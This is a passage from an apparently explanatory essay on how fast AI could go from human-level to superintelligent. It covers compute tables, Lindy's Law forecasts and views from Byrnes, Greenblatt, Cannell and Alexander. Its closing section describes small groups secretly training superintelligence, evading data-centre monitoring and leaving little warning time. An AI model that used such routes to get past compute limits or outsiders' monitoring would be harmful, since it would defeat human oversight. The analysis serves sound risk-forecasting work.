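| Compute to train a human-level AI | First level above human | Second | Third |
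|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.4 hours | 1 day | 10 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 10 days | 100 days | about 3 years |

Cannell thinks even the faster case is unlikely, though possible. He guesses that only about 10% of the GPUs were available to rent at any time, and training across chips scattered around the world would be much less efficient than training in one place. The supply of chips is less of a limit now because the stock has grown a great deal since 2023. It would also be far less restrictive if Byrnes were right about compute, because 10^26 FLOP would then be enough for 5,000 lifetimes of training every day.

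The same chips could make the rise more gradual. A new algorithm that was still a thousand times less efficient than the brain would be useless to someone with ten chips, but a company with a large data centre could already get some use from it. The first version people saw would therefore be weak and need a lot of compute. A large stock of compute makes a new paradigm appear earlier, but it makes the expansion more abrupt only if the algorithm is efficient almost from the start.

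Greenblatt puts the chance of something close to Byrnes's full scenario at about 3%. In that scenario, a small team with computing power equal to fewer than 32 H100 chips takes an AI from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. He gives about a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary progress. He calls his numbers unstable and says he might go slightly above 3% to give some weight to the views of people who think the scenario is more likely.

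Greenblatt also thinks recent history counts somewhat against Byrnes. People who expected a gradual takeoff predicted the massive investment in AI that has since happened, while the idea of a sudden takeoff implies almost nothing about investment. He estimates that this should shift the odds by about two to one toward a gradual takeoff, which changes little for someone who started out fairly sure of a sudden one.

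### Who would find the new paradigm, and when

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the need for a new paradigm is not a reason to stop worrying about AI for now. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. The transformer is nine years old, so his middle estimate for an equally important advance is nine more years. He dates modern deep learning to 2010, which gives sixteen years for an advance of that size.

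The early possibilities matter more to his argument. One simple version of the rule is

chance of waiting longer than t years = T / (T + t)

where T is the number of years since the last advance. The chance that the wait is shorter reaches 25% when t is a third of T. This is three years for another transformer and a little over five for another deep learning, which matches Alexander's figures. Those dates are close to the ones that many people give who expect LLMs alone to be enough.

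The rule is only a rough guide, because the answer depends on which past advances count and when each one began. It also predicts an advance as important as the transformer, which might not produce general intelligence. If such an advance had an even chance of doing so, the 25% chance of an advance in the next three years would mean about a 12% chance of one that produces general intelligence. Alexander thinks the rule is more likely to predict the advance too late than too early, because the number of AI researchers is growing and AI will increasingly help them.

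Byrnes said in 2025 that the new paradigm would probably take 5 to 25 years. Given the state of the research, he doubted it would take less than five, but he didn't rule that out. The formula gives a 36% chance that an advance as large as the transformer will arrive within five years. The two forecasts differ less than they seem to, because Byrnes is forecasting a specific and very demanding advance.

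Alexander also expects little delay between discovery and use. Getting from the transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and they now have the compute. He thinks the leading laboratories won't risk a new paradigm while LLMs still improve with scale. If LLMs stopped improving, the laboratories would spend a few months trying the proposals they already had, and progress would then continue from where LLMs had left off, at about the same speed.

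Alexander expects a new paradigm to continue the existing trend, whereas Byrnes expects it to start far behind LLMs and then suddenly pass them. The transformer fits Alexander's view better, because its lead over older networks grew as developers scaled it up. But it also learned from the same human text as those networks. Companies such as Ineffable Intelligence and AMI Labs have already raised large sums to pursue alternatives without waiting for LLMs to fail.

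LLMs might also make the discovery themselves. Byrnes expects them to help only as other research tools have, such as the programming library PyTorch or a search engine. This comparison already looks too modest, because current LLMs sometimes suggest hypotheses and choose the next experiment under human supervision, which no programming library does. Greenblatt puts the chance that LLMs are the main route to fully automated AI research at about 65%, if AGI arrives before 2035. If they are, an automated workforce might already exist when the new paradigm appears.

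If Byrnes is right about compute, LLMs could find the algorithm more easily. A shortage of chips for experiments may hold back automated research on LLMs, but if a full lifetime of brain-like learning took only 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a laboratory could run 25,000 such experiments with the compute used to train one large LLM. The main limit would then be good ideas, and thousands of LLMs could read the whole neuroscience literature and work together to find them.

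Byrnes's third step would make the search harder, because automated search needs a score that improves as the program gets closer to the answer, and he expects brain-like AI to show few results until it is nearly finished. Researchers might run 25,000 failed experiments and be unable to tell which came closest to working. They would need an early sign of progress, such as how few examples a system needed to learn a simple simulated world. People doing the search themselves would have the same difficulty, and they would also have to persuade someone to fund research without visible results.

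Small-scale tests could also mislead. If the advantage of brain-like learning depended on scale, as the transformer's did, a good algorithm might look ordinary until someone tried it on a large cluster.

Byrnes says he isn't sure he cares whether people or LLMs find the algorithm, because he is mainly concerned with what happens afterwards. But who finds it makes a considerable difference to the speed of an intelligence explosion. If people find it first, the jump starts from a world with modest optimisation power. If a large workforce of LLMs finds it, recalcitrance drops when research is already fast, and the same workforce can start improving the new AI the next day.

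### Actors and warning time

Byrnes expects that if brain-like AI needs as little compute as he thinks, tens of thousands of groups around the world will be able to train a superintelligence once the method is known. Governments could monitor every large data centre and still miss them. Forethought sees the history of scale-dependent gains as moderate evidence that limits on algorithmic research won't work without limits on compute, but limiting compute might not work for brain-like AI either.

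Developers might also release no product that would warn others. Cheap research doesn't need early revenue, and engineers might prefer to build a much better model rather than prepare the current one for customers. Byrnes expects superintelligence to arrive while its developers are still testing, in a world not very different from today's. He thinks a single group with a long lead and excellent secrecy could deliberately slow down, but by months at best.

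The warning time would be much longer if the first version were inefficient. At Cannell's upper estimate of 10^26 FLOP, one lifetime of training would occupy 10,000 high-end chips for about four months. Few groups could afford that, and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing the training run.
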